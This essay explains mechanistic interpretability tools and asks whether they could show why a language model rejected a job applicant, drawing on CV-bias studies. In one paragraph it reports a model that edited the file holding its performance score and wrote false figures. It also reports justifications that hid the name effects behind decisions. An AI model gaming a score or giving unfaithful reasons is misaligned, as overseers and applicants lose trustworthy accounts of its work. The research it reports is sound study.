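An employer that reruns a CV with one fact changed can see how a language model's answer changes, but not how the model got from the CV to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's output through the internal computations that produced it. This research isn't needed for a points-based credit score, because the formula fits on a page. An engineer with a copy of a large language model can print its formula too, but it contains billions of unlabelled numbers.

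When the model processes a CV, each of its layers (successive stages of the calculation) produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and which of them affect the answer.

### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present. To build one for career breaks, a researcher runs the model on several hundred CVs with a break and several hundred without, and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a weight to each activation, as a lender fits weights using past defaults. If the probe recognises breaks in new CVs, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to decide. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what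 they conclude from the mere presence of information.

A probe finds only what somebody looks for. Sparse autoencoders search without a list. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each list of activations x as a sum of fixed patterns:

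x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern and each a is its strength. There can be millions of patterns, but training penalises using many at once, so only a few strengths are nonzero for any piece of text. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is active and give it a label, such as "Texas". They call these patterns "features", although, unlike a scoring model's features, they are not inputs.

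To find out whether a pattern matters, researchers suppress it, strengthen it or swap it for another while the model is running, and check whether the answer changes. This resembles deleting a default from an applicant's file and recalculating her score, except that the change happens inside the calculation.

Attribution graphs link many patterns into a chain from prompt to answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

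1. Researchers train a replacement for the network's neurons, made of labelled patterns like those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and add an error term wherever the replacement's numbers differ, so that the two match exactly on that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active pattern contributes to each later one and to the answer, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection.
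4. They drop the minor contributions. This typically removes nine patterns in ten and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar patterns by hand and test the resulting chain by intervening in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, patterns for Dallas activated patterns for Texas, which combined with patterns for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a more direct path that skipped Texas.

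If the graph is right, the answer should depend on the Texas patterns. To test this, the researchers replaced them with California patterns taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A judge could follow this kind of evidence, because the researchers identify a step, predict its effect and confirm the prediction on the real model.

Most decisions are harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of work, and a CV has hundreds of words. On a test set that left out the easiest cases, the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer model, run without its error terms, predicted the same next word as the original only half the time.

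Several of the gaps would matter in a hiring case. The original method does not explain why the model draws on particular earlier parts of the text at each step. When Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that the model had marked option B as correct, but not how it had identified the right year. The same gap could arise in a choice between "invite" and "reject". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing step to the graphs four months later.

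The graphs also show only active patterns, so they are a poor guide to a rejection that depends on something missing from the CV, such as a driving licence. They can also fail on unusual text. The graph for a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters consisted almost entirely of error terms.

The labels may be the weakest point. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no pattern active in all twelve. In simple addition, where they could check every label, they found many mistakes. A label such as "lacks relevant experience" would be much harder to check.

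### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at detecting users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests in new ways. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported that classifiers built on the autoencoder's patterns did worse than ordinary probes. The autoencoder did help the researchers quickly notice misleading regularities in their data, though they thought they could have found these without it.

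*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result over many datasets, and found that simpler methods also matched the autoencoders at spotting misleading regularities. Their *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative method.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an autoencoder that split the activations perfectly might not beat a simple probe at such a task. He thinks the experiments are better evidence about where interpretability is useful than about autoencoders. He also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful now. That is encouraging for courts, which seldom need a complete account. By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had nevertheless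 given up trying to reverse-engineer models fully and turned to practical problems, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Newer tools on newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic presented a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Given a text, it lists words for each layer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The list included "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

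The company also used the lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. While it was writing the false figures, the list included "manipulation".

An unremarkable list of words would give an employer's lawyer only weak proof that a rejection had nothing to do with the applicant's sex. The patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers deleted the most active ones, the model lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, but it still judged the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A quick yes or no on a CV may be closer to the tasks it could still do, so a factor could influence the decision without appearing on the list. The tool is also still changing. In October, Ayonrinde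 and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) introduced an improved version because noisy data had corrupted the averages used in the original.

Researchers disagree about how far such work can go. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable after all, even in models with trillions of parameters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of explaining whole networks and now puts more effort into uses such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason he gives is that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, a model's written reasons will become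 even weaker evidence of why it rejected someone.

### One CV, two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the experiment closest to a decision that a court might examine. They had language models screen 111 real CVs from IT workers. They submitted each CV several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles.

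With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and the models' interview rates for the groups differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then reached up to 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small, a freely available model, grew from 2 points to 11. When the prompt used Meta's careers page and asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

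Any bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same after they removed that language. Asking for a short justification before the answer eliminated the gap in the three commercial models, but it returned when the prompt also demanded a strict selection.

An employer could therefore hand over a prompt that forbids any use of race and sex, and that prompt would be a false account of the procedure the employer "actually applied". The models in Roy and colleagues' tests largely treated names equally, but a model that does so under one prompt may not do so under another.

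#### What the stated reasons revealed

The written justifications did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out a longer train of thought, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The name and pronoun changed the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning mentioned neither factor in any of those cases.

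In one pair of otherwise identical CVs, the model accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and rejected one called Todd Baker. Both of its texts mentioned a long military career and a dated CV format. The text on Williams described her skills as transferable, while the text on Baker described his lack of experience at modern technology companies as a possible obstacle to the top tier. Either text would be plausible in an invitation or rejection letter, and Baker could dispute the assessment of his experience without ever addressing his name, which had changed the result.

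#### Editing the model

The researchers then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. They took a separate set of invented decision scenarios, averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference is a direction, u, along which the two groups lie apart. They did the same for men and women. While the model screened a CV, they moved its activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

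v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose the texts about white people average 3 on this scale and those about Black people average 1, so the midpoint is 2. If a CV lies at 2.8, the edit moves it to 2 and changes nothing else about the activations. The researchers applied this edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

This was possible only with the four freely available models, because it requires access to the activations. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real CVs. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost about a point or less and the fourth lost 3.7 points.

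With the realistic prompts, the edit also raised the acceptance rate of the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. But closing gaps of the size they found can hardly explain a rise of 13.5 points, so the edit probably also affected something else.

#### What looking inside added

Changing names was enough to find the bias, and an employer can do that without seeing inside the model. Another experiment in the study makes a better case for the internal tools. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Comparing the models' decisions cannot show why, because colleges also differ in prestige and location. But neutralising the race direction,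 which was built from quite different texts, removed most of the gap. The researchers regard this as their strongest evidence that race was the reason.

They also tried to use a sparse autoencoder to predict which models would become biased under realistic prompts. The early results were suggestive but inconsistent, and they had too few models to draw a conclusion. In this study, as in Google DeepMind's, the useful results came from the simpler tool.

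The study is limited as evidence because it covered two races and two sexes, real CVs from only one profession, and prompts without detailed job descriptions.

### Do the tools meet the Court's requirements?

Counterfactuals and attributions describe how a model's output responds to its inputs. The internal tools examine the calculation itself, so they come closer to the procedure "actually applied" (requirement 1). But researchers define a good explanation more narrowly than the law does. The definition of a valid mechanistic explanation cited in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) covers only the network, not how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. The employer would still have to explain that random choice, along with the prompt and the cut-off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, for AI systems that work in many steps, compliance is likely to depend more on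 reconstructing inputs, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's reasoning.

An attribution graph also relies on an imitation of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this replacement model may produce the same numbers as the original by a different route. They reduce the risk by testing the chain on the original model, which LIME does not do. Their predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

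The internal tools could contribute most to requirement 2, which entitles the applicant to understand which of her data the employer used. A list of the data in her CV would include the alumni network but not the race that the model associated with it. The Court of Justice treats data that a controller generates about a person as that person's personal data, so the applicant could argue that the inferred race belongs on the list. No ruling has considered an inference that exists only in a model's activations.

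An attribution graph covers one result, so it suits the half of requirement 3 that concerns the individual decision. The other half, explaining how the mechanism works in general, is harder to meet because Ameisen and colleagues found most connections that hold across prompts difficult to understand. Interpretability doesn't help with requirement 7, since only the employer's records show which score it used. Under requirement 6, an employer that chose a language model cannot use the excuse that interpretability research is too new.

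The main obstacle is the form of these graphs. Even after pruning, they often have hundreds of patterns and tens of thousands of connections. The Court rejected this kind of detailed description of every step (requirement 5), and no applicant would find it concise or intelligible (requirement 4). Somebody has to turn the graph into a sentence, and that sentence depends on the labels.

### Could a court's expert use them?

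The requirements on the form of an explanation protect the applicant, not an expert who examines the model for a court or regulator. Some researchers see a role for interpretability tools in such examinations. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) presents work on models' internals and regulatory audits as supporting each other.

In its letter, the employer told the hypothetical applicant with the two-year career break that she lacks recent experience. She suspects that the model took the break as a sign that she has children. Deleting the break from her CV cannot settle this, because it removes both the gap in her experience and the sign of parenthood. The court's expert could instead build a parenthood direction using Karvonen and Marks's method, then use it to edit the model without changing the CV.

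| Version | Rejections in 100 runs |
| --- | --- |
| CV as she sent it | 70 |
| Without the career break | 40 |
| Break kept, parenthood direction moved to the midpoint | 45 |
| Break kept, an unrelated direction moved equally far | 69 |

The third row suggests that most of the career break's effect depended on the model's representation of parenthood, and the fourth suggests that the edit did not simply disturb the model. The employer could reply that texts about parents mention career breaks more often, so the direction may partly represent time out of work. The expert would then have to repeat the test with people who took breaks for other reasons, such as illness. If the result held, the court could find the letter inaccurate, and the applicant would receive a one-sentence explanation that she can understand and use.

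Sceptics have good reasons to resist even this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers can interpret the same chain of computation in several ways and that the methods have had little use outside research. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that people already propose these methods for regulatory compliance, although relying on unstable single results can create unjustified confidence. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk.

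These objections are strongest against an expert who certifies that a letter is complete, because she would have to show that nothing else in the network affected the decision, and nobody can do that for a large language model. They are weaker against an expert who shows that the letter omits something. She needs only a controlled test showing that a single omitted factor changes the number of rejections. The court can judge that test without accepting anyone's account of the network, and the other side's expert can repeat it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important check on their graphs.

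The same evidence is less reliable when the employer or the model's supplier produces it, because the analyst makes many choices. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, typically tried their interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable in research, but a party to a lawsuit could just as easily report the layer with the smallest effect. A court could require both sides to fix the layer, the direction and the number of runs before anyone sees a result. It should also ask whether a simpler test would be enough, such as replacing a name, which takes minutes and needs no theory about activations.

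Using these methods in a court case requires access to the model. Outsiders can use some of the tools, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) covers only models whose weights anyone can download. An employer that rents its model cannot hand over the model's activations, so a court would need the supplier's cooperation. But an employer that screens CVs with a downloadable model can keep a copy of the version it used for an expert to examine when the case reaches court.
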